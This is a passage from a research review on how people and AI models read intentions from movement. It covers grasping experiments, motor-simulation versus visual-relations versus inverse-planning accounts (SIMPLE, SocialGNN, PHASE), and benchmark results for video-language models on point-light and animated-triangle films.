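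The last three rows suggest that scores also depend on how much the intentions change the movement. The viewers, the actor and the camera were the same in all three tasks, yet the scores ran from 58% to 85%. People reaching for a cylinder open their fingers wider and faster when it will go into a big box than when it will go into a small one. In the recordings for the passing experiment, people also moved differently depending on their purpose, but much of that difference came from having a partner in the room. Only where they held the block specifically reflected the intention to pass it. They held it lower, probably to leave room for the other person's hand.

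People can see where someone will reach more easily than why. *Subtle predictive movements reveal actions regardless of social context* used videos of people about to tap one of two targets on a transparent screen while a partner tried to reach it first or at the same time. New observers could predict the target before the finger had left its starting position, even in the competitive version, when the person had reason to hide it. The useful information was spread over the whole body.

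Familiarity with the actor may have helped too. De Marco and colleagues showed one person throughout and revealed the ending in a tenth of the trials, so viewers could learn her habits. When there were four actors and four cups, and viewers saw each clip only once, they had to find a pattern common to all the actors. A rule based on wrist height may also work less well when the cups differ in height.

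The setting is harder to assess, because nearly all these experimenters removed anything in it that would reveal the intention. The dinner-table scene was more natural than an arm and a bottle, but it contained no clue to whether the person would drink, and it may even have drawn attention away from the hand. When Arcuri and colleagues showed a second group the whole person, they expected the face to help. Viewers looked at the face far more than at the arm or hand, yet the score stayed almost the same, at 0.544. The face provided little information because the actors' gaze and head movements did not appear to differ between passing and placing.

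An informative setting helps people judge intentions. *Investigating the ability to read others' intentions using humanoid robots* (Sciutti, Ansuini and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone reaching for a drawer with an unopened bottle of wine on the table. An onlooker will guess that the person wants a corkscrew rather than a fork, however the hand moves.

Ansuini and colleagues describe an experiment that tested how viewers use setting and movement when the two conflict. Viewers watched a person take a few steps and predicted whether the person would keep walking or start to crawl. They were most accurate when they could combine the movement with the position of a table and a ball. When the experimenters digitally moved the ball so that it no longer fitted the movement, viewers relied on the movement. But someone preparing to crawl moves very differently from someone who keeps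 walking, so the result may not apply to reaching for a bottle or a cup. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that observers rely on the setting before an action starts and give more weight to the movement as it unfolds.

### What a movement encodes and what a viewer reads out

A viewer who scores 50% may have missed a difference, or there may have been no difference to see. Rutkowska and colleagues could not tell which, because they had not measured their actors' movements. Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023), in *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, used a method that can separate the two possibilities. They call the information in the movement "encoding" and the information a particular viewer uses "readout".

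They took 60 reaches from the same kind of recordings of pouring and drinking. For each one they averaged the 16 features over each quarter of the movement, which gave a list of 64 numbers, $K$. A logistic model turns this list into a probability:

$$P(\text{pour} \mid K) = \sigma(\beta \cdot K + \beta_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weights $\beta$ determine how much each of the 64 numbers counts for or against "pour", and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88% and a sum of −2 gives 12%.

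Scaliti and colleagues measured encoding by fitting this model to what the person in the film went on to do. They measured readout by fitting it to viewers' answers, separately for each of 20 viewers. The two sets of weights can then be compared directly. If the hand's tilt has a large weight in the encoding model and none in a viewer's readout model, the tilt carries information that this viewer doesn't use.

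The method also gives a value for each clip. Suppose that in one pouring clip the wrist is at a middling height but the tilt of the hand is typical of pouring. The encoding model might give a sum of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of pouring. For a viewer who looks only at the wrist, the sum would be near 0, and the viewer would have to guess.

This was roughly what happened. Three features carried most of the information: the height of the wrist, its sideways path and the tilt of the back of the hand. Most viewers used the height, many also used the sideways path a little, and only a few used the tilt. In a separate check, eight other people compared pairs of clips and judged which one showed the wrist rising higher. Their results confirmed that wrist height is easy to see.

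The encoding model classified all 60 clips correctly, but these were the same clips used to fit it. With 64 numbers for 60 clips, a perfect fit is not surprising, although the fitting procedure discouraged the use of many features. Accuracy remained well above chance when the experimenters tested the models on clips left out of the fitting. The experimenters also made the viewers' task easier by choosing clips that people should get right about 75% of the time.

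As with the arrowheads, viewers can answer correctly without thinking about intentions, here by sorting high wrists from low ones. Scaliti and colleagues addressed this with a task in which the reach seemed irrelevant. An hour before judging any intentions, viewers watched the same reaches, each followed by a photograph of a man drinking or pouring, and pressed a button to report what the photograph showed. They responded faster when the photograph matched the intention behind the reach. They were also more likely to look first at the relevant part of the picture, such as the man's mouth when he was drinking. These first looks came about 200 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, while deliberate judgements of the reaches took more than 600 milliseconds.

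The size of the effect depended on how much information the viewer used from a clip. Clips with plenty of information that the viewer did not use had no effect. Scaliti and colleagues conclude that people pick up intentions quickly and without trying. But the photograph matched the reach in 75% of the 240 trials, so viewers could have learned that a high wrist usually came before a picture of drinking. They could then have used the movement to predict the picture, perhaps without representing what the person wanted. An experiment with equal numbers of matching and non-matching trials would help to decide between these explanations.

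### Viewers who move like the actor

If viewers use different features, one reason may be that they move differently themselves. De Marco and colleagues asked their 21 volunteers to perform the actions with the boxes and hands before watching the actor, then compared each volunteer's movements with the actor's throughout the reach.

Volunteers whose own fingers opened and closed more like the actor's were more accurate in choosing between the big and the small box. The correlation was 0.65, so similarity accounted for about 42% of the variation in accuracy. One explanation is that people understand a movement by simulating it with their own motor system.

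The result was less clear for social intentions. When volunteers distinguished the big box from a person's hands, those whose acceleration was closer to the actor's tended to do better, but this link was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. For the small box and hands, none of the similarity measures was related to how well volunteers did. However, volunteers who turned their hand similarly to the actor for these two targets tended to judge them better.

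These results are correlations in a small group with one actor. The similarity measure also combined movements towards both targets, so a volunteer could score highly by making the same clear distinction between big and small boxes as the actor did. People who make that distinction in their own movements may know better what to look for. Experimenters could use several actors who move in different styles to test whether each viewer does best with the actor who moves most like them. The experiment with animations by autistic and non-autistic people was closer to this design, but only the non-autistic viewers did better with animations made by their own group.

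### Choosing a human baseline

An AI model's score on this kind of test should be compared with human scores, and the bottle experiments provide several. People got 51.9% right on a broad set of grasps and 67.7% on a set selected to be easy. A model that scored 52% on the broad set would match people, but random guessing would score about 50%. The comparison is more informative on the easy set, but the human score there doesn't represent how well people judge ordinary grasps. Anyone who reports a human baseline should therefore say how they chose the clips.

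The classifier's 92.3% shows that a model with precise measurements could read these reaches far better than viewers do. A video-language model may or may not be able to extract the same measurements from video. It might not need to perceive motion to use the cue people rely on most, because the height of a wrist is visible in a still. But a reach lasts about a second, so a model that sees one frame per second will often miss the right moment.

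An average may also describe hardly anyone. In the study by Arcuri and colleagues, some viewers read the movements well and others read them backwards. Among viewers who saw only the arm, confidence did not indicate who was right. It was more informative among those who also saw the face, who were correct 61.7% of the time when they felt most certain and 51.4% when they felt least certain.

Outside the laboratory, people have more information about each other's intentions. Someone at a dinner table knows whether the other person's cup is full and whether they have just asked for the salt. Scaliti and colleagues suggest that such knowledge narrows the possibilities and that the movement then helps people choose among those that remain. Sciutti and colleagues also point out that people watching a film take no part in the action, whereas in a real encounter each person can respond to the other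 and adjust.

Ansuini and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played table tennis in a dark room where only the table, the net and the ball were visible. Seeing each other's rackets helped players most when they cooperated to keep the ball going, while seeing the opponent's body helped most when they competed. People evidently need to see different things depending on what they are trying to do together. The porter in the corridor can slow his trolley, catch the nurse's eye and see whether she steps back further, so he doesn't have to judge her intention from half a step.

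## Theories and computer models of how movement is understood

The volunteers who moved like the actor may have judged her reaches better because they simulated those reaches with their own motor systems. If people read all movement that way, a machine without muscles is at a serious disadvantage. But researchers have also proposed two explanations that don't involve the observer's body, and have built working computer models of both.

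### Three accounts and their predictions

According to the motor-simulation account, observers work out what a movement is for by covertly imitating it and drawing on their knowledge of what they would be doing if they moved that way.

According to the visual-relations account, the visual system detects how people and things are related, such as who is touching or looking at whom, and recognises a fight or a shared task from the pattern of these relations.

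Inverse planning means inferring a goal from movement by working out which goal would make that movement a sensible choice. For example, a detour is sensible only if something blocks the direct path, like the wall in the infant experiment.

A porter who simulates the nurse's half step would recognise it as the step he takes to let someone pass. If he relies on visual relations, he would notice which way she has turned and whether she is still looking at her colleague. If he uses inverse planning, he would compare her step with what she would do if she wanted to let the robot through or if she wanted to leave.

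| Account | What a machine would need | Where such a machine should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Motor simulation | A motor system like that of the person it observes | Movements its own body cannot make |
| Visual relations | Who touches or looks at whom, moment by moment | Interactions that look alike but have different purposes |
| Inverse planning | A model of how people choose actions and how things move | Behaviour its planner would never produce, and decisions needed at once |

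### People born without arms

Motor simulation became influential after researchers discovered mirror neurons in macaques. These cells respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees the same action. In the strongest version of the theory, an observer's brain translates a movement directly into motor commands, and only this translation lets the observer immediately understand what the other person is doing.

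Researchers can test the theory by studying people with brain damage, but damage to the motor system usually extends to other areas, so a patient who fails to recognise actions may have lost something else. Patients who still recognise actions are more informative. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) describes a man whose motor areas wasted away over three years. He had more and more trouble performing actions, but he recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

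People born without arms provide a cleaner test, because they have never made an arm movement and their motor cortex does not appear to represent the missing limbs. If simulation is necessary for understanding movement, they should have trouble with other people's arm movements. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested five such people. In 2023 they added three more and compared all eight with 27 people with typical limbs. Some of the eight had shortened arms or a few fingers, and one also had no legs.

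In the first experiment, an actress mimed 20 familiar actions, such as playing the guitar. Participants saw each action in 14 versions, from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds long, and said after each version what she was doing. The people born without arms recognised the actions after a median of 4.3 versions and the comparison group after 4.7, so both groups needed a little under a second of film. The data were six times more likely if the people without arms were at least as good as the comparison group than if they were worse.

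The second experiment used five-second point-light displays, each with 12 dots. Half showed actions that viewers recognise mainly from the arms, such as fishing, and half showed actions they can recognise without seeing the arms, such as walking backwards. Participants had to name each action without a list of options.

| Group | Arm actions named (median of 20) | Other actions named (median of 20) |
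|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without arms, with legs | 10 | 18 |
| 27 people with typical limbs | 14 | 17 |

The participant without arms or legs did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, all eight recognised nearly every one, so the actions were familiar to them.

Two of the five participants in the 2016 study did slightly better with arm actions than with other actions, relative to the comparison group, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza took this as proof that vision alone can interpret even the sparsest displays. They withdrew that conclusion after testing more people. They now think that vision is normally enough, and that imitation helps when a movement is too unfamiliar or degraded to match anything in memory. Covert imitation could keep the movement in mind for longer, or let the observer recognise it by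 mentally performing it, as some people who can no longer read recognise a letter by tracing it.

The evidence for this supporting role is moderate. It depends mainly on the contrast between arm actions and other actions, because the two groups' scores on arm actions alone differed only weakly. People born without arms may also have developed unusually good vision for arm movements, in which case their success with mimed actions would be weaker evidence about everyone else. Vannuscorps and Caramazza consider this unlikely, partly because people born without arms recognise actions using much the same brain network as others.

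Studies of other body parts have mixed results. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently. But in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people whether pictured hands were left or right hands, and people born with one hand made more errors than two-handed people and amputees. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, people take longer over this task when it would be harder to put their own hand in the pictured position, which suggests that they imagine doing so. However, people born with one hand have also never seen a second hand of their own, so they may lack visual experience as well as motor control. Telling left hands from right hands is also very different from judging what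 someone wants.

### Do models fail because they have no body?

Kadambi and colleagues found that video-language models did little better than chance on point-light displays, and they suggest this is partly because the models have no body. They argue that people understand actions through their own bodily experience and predictions based on it. A model has no experience of being tired, for example, even though it can process a sentence about it.

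The results from people born without arms lend this some support, since these people had trouble with exactly this kind of display, although they still named half of the arm actions without any options to choose from. However, they have bodies and have spent their lives moving among other people, so we can't tell from their scores how having no body at all would affect performance.

A simpler explanation is the models' input. Kadambi and colleagues gave them eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels from the middle of each film, or about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they combined the eight frames into a single image, in two rows of four. The participants with and without arms needed more than three times as long to recognise mimed actions in ordinary video, where the whole body was visible. Researchers would need to show people the same eight frames,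 or give the models the full five seconds, before blaming the missing body.

Two computer models without bodies have come close to human performance at interpreting animated shapes, so a machine can probably recognise some kinds of social meaning without a body. These results don't refute the motor account, because the shapes have no limbs to imitate.

### How SIMPLE infers a goal

The inverse-planning model is called SIMPLE, short for "simulation, planning and local estimation". *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with a set of animated-shapes films, and *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) tested it more thoroughly. In each film, two trapezoids act as agents in a flat space with walls, a coloured landmark in each corner, and circles that they can carry or push if they are strong enough.

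SIMPLE explains a film by finding out which hypothesis would have produced it. A hypothesis $h$ about agents $i$ and $j$ has six parts, three for each agent. Agent $i$ has a goal $g_i$, such as getting the blue circle to the yellow landmark, and a strength $f_i$, which is the largest force it can exert. The third part, $\alpha_{ij}$, describes how it treats agent $j$: 1 for helping, −1 for hindering and 0 for neither. This number determines what agent $i$ finds rewarding:

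$$R_i = (1 - |\alpha_{ij}|)\,R(g_i) + \alpha_{ij}\,R(g_j) + C$$

Here $R(g)$ is the reward for progress towards a goal and $C$ is the penalty for acting. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is 0, agent $i$ pursues its own goal. If it is 1, the first term disappears and $i$ gains reward whenever agent $j$ makes progress. If it is −1, $i$ loses reward whenever $j$ makes progress, so it hinders $j$.

For each hypothesis, a planner chooses actions for both agents and a physics engine works out the results, including collisions and blocked paths. The planner also allows for what each agent can see. An agent that hasn't seen the blue circle has to look for it, so a detour may be a search. The result is a simulated path for every agent and object, which SIMPLE compares with the path in the film:

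$$P(s^{1:T} \mid h) = e^{-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s^t - \hat{s}^t \rVert}$$

The observed state at step $t$ is $s^t$, the simulated one is $\hat{s}^t$, and the double bars denote the distance between them. This likelihood falls exponentially as the total distance grows, at a rate set by $\beta$. Multiplying each hypothesis's likelihood by its prior probability, then scaling the results so they add up to 1, gives the probability of each hypothesis.

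Suppose a red agent approaches a green one that is struggling with a circle, and the only question is whether red is helping or hindering. The two have equal priors and $\beta$ is 1. The path simulated for helping differs from the film by a total of 1, and the path for hindering by 3. Then

$$P(\text{helping}) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-3}} = \frac{0.368}{0.368 + 0.050} \approx 0.88$$

and hindering gets the remaining 0.12. Only the difference between the errors matters here, so errors of 11 and 13 would give the same answer. Priors can shift it: if hindering had been three times as likely as helping to begin with, the probability of helping would fall to 0.71.

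In practice, Ying and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a total difference of 2 would have little effect. But the distances add up over the whole film, at four steps a second. In a ten-second film, a helping path that is one unit closer at every step is 40 units closer in total, which again gives 0.88.

Each agent has 36 possible goals, so two agents have 1,296 possible pairs of goals, before counting their strengths and relations. SIMPLE can't simulate them all, so it starts with 15 hypotheses based on visual cues that are quick to compute, such as which landmark an agent ended up near. It then revises them over six rounds. In each round, it proposes a new hypothesis from a stretch of ten steps, favouring stretches where the simulation differed most from the film. The better the new hypothesis matches the film, the more likely it is to replace the old one. The final probability of a goal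 is the total probability of the remaining hypotheses that include it.

### The PHASE films

The films come from PHASE, a data set of 500 animations lasting 10 to 25 seconds each. Netanyahu and colleagues used 320 for training models, 80 for tuning them and 100 for testing. Relations are friendly in 200 of the animations, adversarial in 192 and neutral in 108. Most of the test animations have wall layouts that appear nowhere else in the set, so a model can't succeed by memorizing layouts.

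The simulator assigns the shapes their goals, so viewers can be right or wrong about them, unlike with Heider and Simmel's triangles. The films also look social to people. In one experiment, 130 viewers chose from 23 labels such as "stealing", "guiding" and "playing tug of war". For 18 of those labels, there was at least one film where half or more of the viewers chose that label. In a separate experiment, three people controlled the shapes in matching scenes. Other viewers rated how likely a person would be to behave like the shapes, and gave the human-controlled films 4.06 out of 5 and the simulated ones 3.98.

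Ying and colleagues asked 200 people to judge the test films, with 20 people for each film. On average, they identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations. Guessing would give about 3% for the 36 goals and 33% for the three relations. Human accuracy was higher in the 2021 test, at 97% for goals and 99% for relations, but that test scored the most common answer for each film, which cancels out many individual mistakes.

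In 2021, SIMPLE correctly identified 87% of the agents' goals and 88% of their relations. Two neural networks built to recognise group activities identified 41% and 49% of the goals, and 77% and 61% of the relations. SIMPLE also predicted where the agents and objects would move over the next five seconds. Its average error was 3.84 units, compared with more than 7 for two networks built to predict people's paths. Netanyahu and colleagues concluded that motion patterns alone can't capture the meaning of an interaction.

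### Recognising relations from contact

Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, suspected that the networks had failed because they lacked the right visual structure. Their network, SocialGNN, turns each frame into a graph. Agents and objects are the nodes, each with a position, velocity, angle and size, and a link joins any two that are touching. The network computes a description of each link from the two things it joins, combines these descriptions over time, and classifies the film as friendly, neutral or adversarial, without representing goals or running simulations.

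SocialGNN's judgments agreed with people's almost as closely as people agree with one another. It beat SIMPLE on films similar to those it had trained on. SIMPLE did better on the 100 films with new layouts and interactions, but it used thousands of times as much computing power. A network given the same contact information in a plain list instead of a graph did no better than one given no contact information.

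Malik and Isik scored both models against people's most common rating of each film rather than against the simulator's settings. The ratings often differed from the settings. In 296 of the films, neither agent aimed to help or hinder the other, but the most common rating was friendly for 80 of these and adversarial for 120. If two agents independently want the blue circle at the green landmark, they look like a team. Scoring against ratings makes sense for a theory of human perception, but it favoured SocialGNN, which had learned from such ratings, over SIMPLE, which had not.

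Qin, Malik and Isik (2025), in *Relational Information Predicts Human Behavior and Neural Responses to Complex Social Scenes*, went further and kept only the links. For each frame of a PHASE film, their network receives 12 ones and zeros that record which of the four agents and objects are touching, with no information about positions, speeds or walls. On the 100 films with new layouts, it matched both SIMPLE and a retuned SocialGNN, at about the level of human agreement.

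This is the best evidence for the visual-relations account, and it also makes the relation scores of every model tested on PHASE weaker evidence of social understanding. If the timing of touches is enough to sort the films into friendly, neutral and adversarial, a model can score well without inferring what the agents want. Goals are a harder test, because contact doesn't indicate which corner an agent is heading for. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that contact is probably not enough to identify accidental touches either.

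For videos of real people, the researchers used links based on gaze instead of contact. Human annotators marked where each person was looking in 299 YouTube videos. SocialGNN performed above chance at judging whether two people were interacting, but far below humans. A network given only the gaze links did better than SocialGNN. A robot would have to work out gaze directions without human annotators.

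People may use visual relations and inverse planning together. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned 25 people as they watched PHASE films. SocialGNN, which uses visual relations, and SIMPLE, which uses inverse planning, each explained part of the brain activity that the other did not. SocialGNN matched brain activity best in the early to middle part of a film, while SIMPLE's match grew towards the end. This would make sense if people first see that two agents are struggling over something and then work out why, but the timing analysis was exploratory.

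### Why a tug-of-war misleads a model

In March 2026, Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with an extended SocialGNN and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google video-language model from 2025, testing them on goals as well as relations. They also tested a version of SIMPLE without physics, which uses only facts such as "the red agent is touching the circle". This time, the simulator's settings determined the right answers.

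SIMPLE was the most accurate model on both tasks. Ying and colleagues show the overall scores only in a chart, but they report how closely each model's probabilities matched the distribution of human answers. SIMPLE's correlation was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. SocialGNN, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the version without physics were all below 0.6.

The models differed most in the competing scenes, where two agents want the same circle in different places. People identified 76% of the goals in these scenes and SIMPLE 59%, its lowest score for any type of scene. SIMPLE recognised 91% of the relations, but SocialGNN recognised none and often mistook competition for collaboration. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eleven competing films, in which SIMPLE got ten relations and 13 of 22 goals right, so they are rough estimates.

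Many of these scenes turn into a tug-of-war. If red pulls the circle left with a force of 5 while green pulls it right with a force of 4, the circle creeps left with both agents attached. Two weak agents carrying a heavy circle left together would produce the same contacts and the same slow movement of all three shapes. A model that has learned to associate shared movement with cooperation will therefore classify the tug-of-war as cooperation.

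SIMPLE has to find goals and strengths that reproduce the whole path. Two agents heading for the same landmark might move slowly, but they would have no reason to jerk the circle back and forth. If the path is irregular, simulations of teamwork fit it badly, so SIMPLE gives them less probability. The agents' individual goals are harder to determine than whether they are cooperating, because pulling the circle towards the red landmark looks much like pulling it away from the yellow one. In one film, green steals the circle to take it somewhere else, and SIMPLE correctly detects hostility but wrongly infers that green is mainly trying to thwart red.

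Physics matters in peaceful scenes too. The version of the model without physics often correctly classified two agents with separate goals as neutral towards each other, but it identified only 35% of their goals. It could not infer whether an agent was strong enough to move the circle it was pushing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is harder to interpret. Its instructions explained the shapes, walls and landmarks and listed all 36 goals, but unlike SocialGNN, it had no training on PHASE. Ying and colleagues suggest that it lacks physical common sense. It may also have missed much of the movement. If the researchers kept Google's default of one frame per second, the model received ten of the 200 frames in a ten-second film, and a brief reversal in a tug-of-war could fall between two of those ten. They tested no other video-language model, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

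### What SIMPLE gets that a camera does not supply

SIMPLE receives the exact position of every agent and object at every step, along with their sizes and the layout of the walls, rather than images. It is also told which shapes are agents and given a complete list of their possible goals. A camera supplies only pixels, so a robot would have to estimate all of this while people blocked its view of one another. SocialGNN also receives clean positions and contacts on PHASE, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the shapes in the video.

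SIMPLE's greatest advantage is that it uses the same planner and physics engine that generated the films. The true explanation is therefore always among those it can simulate, and a correct hypothesis should reproduce how the agents move as well as where they go. No one has an equivalent planner for a real person, such as a nurse. The 100 films in which people steered the agents would be a fairer test, because no software planned the moves and viewers found them as lifelike as the generated films. SIMPLE also needed some training, although Ying and colleagues present it as needing none, because it contains a small network that learned to estimate the agents' strength from PHASE films.

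They acknowledge that flat shapes are a crude substitute for bodies with joints and a gaze, and that SIMPLE is too slow to explain how people read a scene at a glance. One remedy they propose is to train a fast network to reproduce SIMPLE's answers. In the hospital corridor, that network would still need estimates of where the nurse is, what she can see and what she might want, and it would have to produce an answer in time for the robot to respond.

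## Testing AI models with motion and nothing else

Unlike SIMPLE, a video-language model has to find the shapes in the pixels before it can interpret them, so it can fail by missing a movement or by misunderstanding it. Researchers have tested such models with point-light displays and animated shapes, but they have to convert each film into input the model accepts. Most have reduced it to a few stills, while the people they compared the models with usually saw the moving version.

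### Eight frames of moving dots

ActPLD, the test that Kadambi and colleagues published in September 2025, has 158 point-light clips of one person and 70 of two people. The dots follow real movements recorded with motion capture. Actors on their own walk, dance, mop the floor or direct traffic, for example, and pairs shake hands, quarrel or comfort each other. Thirty-six of the pair clips come from Valeria Manera's set, in which one person makes a gesture and the other responds.

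Six models answered two questions about each clip, one about the action and one about the intention behind it. Each question had three options, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time on average.

| Model | One person: action | One person: intention | Two people: action | Two people: intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 44% | 33% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 37% | 41% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41% | 37% | 26% | 34% |
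| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 31% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 37% | 46% | 27% | 34% |
| Average | 37% | 38% | 34% | 36% |

It isn't clear which Qwen model this was. Kadambi and colleagues name the 72-billion-parameter version in their methods and the 7-billion-parameter version in their results.

Guessing on 158 clips gives a score between 26% and 41% about 19 times in 20, so only GPT-4o's 44% and Qwen's 46% are clearly better than chance. With 70 clips the range is 22% to 44%, and only Gemini's 48% is outside it. Kadambi and colleagues describe all the models as above chance, but Gemini scored below the chance level of 33% on both questions about single actors, and so did several models on pairs.

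The models also described each clip in their own words. For single actors, the overall averages ranged from 34% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 40% for GPT-4o. These averages combine the descriptions with the multiple-choice answers, but the 33% chance level applies only to multiple choice. For pairs, the overall averages ranged from 29% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's lead depends partly on its descriptions, 54% and 56% of which were judged correct, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the model used to judge them.

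Two people each judged 30 clips from each set, averaging 93% correct on single actors and 97% on pairs. Their written descriptions suggest that having three options made this much easier, because they could rule out wrong answers without recognising the action. One described a clip as "two people fighting" but still correctly chose "conversation", because the other two options were about sitting down. The other saw one person wave and the second come closer, and correctly chose "look at the ceiling" over squats and holding hands. The models were given the same kind of options, but these improved their results little.

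They also had far less to look at. The eight consecutive frames that each model received have seven gaps between them, so at $f$ frames per second they cover

$$T = \frac{8 - 1}{f}$$

seconds. Kadambi and colleagues do not report the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, $T$ would be 0.23 seconds. At 60 it would be 0.12 and at 120 only 0.06. Someone walking takes about half a second for each step, so even the slowest of these rates shows less than half a step. In Manera's clips, a quarter of a second might contain part of the gesture or part of the response, but hardly both. If a model's answer was uninformative, the software tried an earlier or later window, up to three times.

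The human judges must have seen much more than a quarter of a second of movement, because one described a figure "sitting and then standing and then sitting back down", which takes longer than that.

The frames were also small, at 128 by 128 pixels. With the 28-pixel patches in Anthropic's current guide, each frame would become just 25 tokens. If a standing figure filled the frame, one patch would cover more than a fifth of its height, enough to hold both the elbow and the wrist. ActPLD is therefore good evidence that models of 2025 could barely name an action from a fraction of a second of tiny dots, but weak evidence of how well they would have understood the whole film.

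### Twenty seconds of triangles in sixteen stills

Zhang and colleagues made the opposite compromise in August 2026, covering each film in full but sampling few frames. They used versions of the twelve Frith-Happé films that last about 20 seconds, took 16 evenly spaced frames from each, numbered them and arranged them in a single image as a four-by-four grid. Neighbouring frames are about 1.3 seconds apart, so one triangle could nudge the other and withdraw without either movement appearing.

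Nine models each wrote three descriptions of what happened in each film. Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B) scored the descriptions on Castelli's scales for intentionality and appropriateness. The scoring models were given the film's plot, which the human raters in the original studies also knew, but were not told which model had written the description. The table gives the scores for the four mental-state films.

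| | Intentionality (0 to 5) | Appropriateness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Average of the nine models | 2.31 | 0.94 |
| Typical adults, 2002 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
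| Autistic adults, 2002 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The models scored much closer to typical adults on the goal-directed films. They fell short mostly in describing one triangle as influencing the other's mind. Gemini 3 Pro fell well short here even though it made no mistakes on the same paper's test of taking another person's viewpoint.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the results as distances between averages. From the models' average to that of typical adults, the distance is

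$$\sqrt{(2.31 - 4.3)^2 + (0.94 - 1.7)^2} \approx 2.13$$

and to that of autistic adults it is 0.73. All nine models are individually closer to the autistic adults' average as well. This is geometry and not a diagnosis, as Zhang and colleagues stress. It doesn't even mean that the scores are alike. On average, the models attributed less intention than the autistic adults but described the plots more accurately, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than the autistic adults on both scales.

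The comparison with typical adults is also uneven. Those adults watched the longer original films in motion, and human raters scored their descriptions, whereas AI judges scored the models' descriptions. The AI judges came within half a point of the known human scores almost every time on fourteen examples, but no human rated the models' descriptions. Zhang and colleagues also found that their first instructions to the judges included the typical adults' score for the type of film being judged, which could have pulled the judges towards it. After they removed that score, the models' average intentionality fell from 2.46 to 2.31.

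### Films run backwards

Numbering the sixteen frames should have helped any model that had trouble working out their order. With the numbers, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the mental-state films, less to the goal-directed ones and the least to the random ones. None did so without them. But the average for the mental-state films rose only from 2.25 to 2.31. Gemini 3 Pro improved entirely by attributing less intention to the other two types of film, while GPT-5.5 did attribute more to the mental-state films.

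Zhang and colleagues then gave four of the models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) two altered versions of every film. The time-reversed version showed the frames in reverse order but still numbered them 1 to 16, and the researchers did not tell the models about the change. The other version was a single still from the middle of the film, which the instructions described as one frame of a short animation.

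| Type of film | Score | Forwards | Backwards | Single still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state | Intentionality | 2.65 | 2.56 | 1.96 |
| Mental-state | Appropriateness | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Goal-directed | Intentionality | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Goal-directed | Appropriateness | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Random | Intentionality | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.48 |
| Random | Appropriateness | 2.19 | 2.35 | 1.00 |

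Playing the films backwards made almost no difference to the models' scores. The intentionality score alone would be weak evidence that the models ignored the order of events, because Heider and Simmel's viewers also saw intentions in a reversed film, though they told different stories about it. The appropriateness score is better evidence, because it measures how well a description fits the script, which runs forwards. In the coaxing film, a viewer who followed the reversed frames would see the small triangle end up inside the box, so their description should fit the script less well. The models' descriptions fitted it about equally well in both directions, so they probably depended little on the order of events. However, the appropriateness score was already near 1 out of 3, so it had little room to drop.

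When shown a single still instead of all sixteen frames, the models gave the mental-state films an intentionality score of 1.96, about three quarters of their score with the full set. Much of the apparent mind-reading could therefore come from how the scene looks, such as two triangles near a box. But with only one still, the models also saw more intention in the random films, and the gap between the mental-state and random films shrank from 1.67 points to 0.48. So the models used the additional frames to tell purposeful films from random ones, though they made little use of the frames' order.

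Comparing different types of film matters because a test that uses a single frame can mislead. *PixFoundation 2.0* (2025) describes a test in which models mark the object that a phrase refers to. A model can pass the single-frame version without understanding any motion by labelling everything as background.

These results are rough. The models described each altered film only once, and the same four models' intentionality scores average 2.44 in the main table, not 2.65. A change of 0.09 between playing a film forwards and backwards is too small to interpret.

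Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the grid gave different results from video, but only with three films and one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is not among the nine. Its scores for the grid were 86% similar to its scores for video. This measures agreement, not accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether video helped. The figures are also erratic, since the results from 32 separate frames were less similar to the video results than those from 16 were. The video was also far from full rate, since it used 11,571 tokens, which would be at most about 45 frames at 258 tokens per frame.

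### Patterns that disappear in a still

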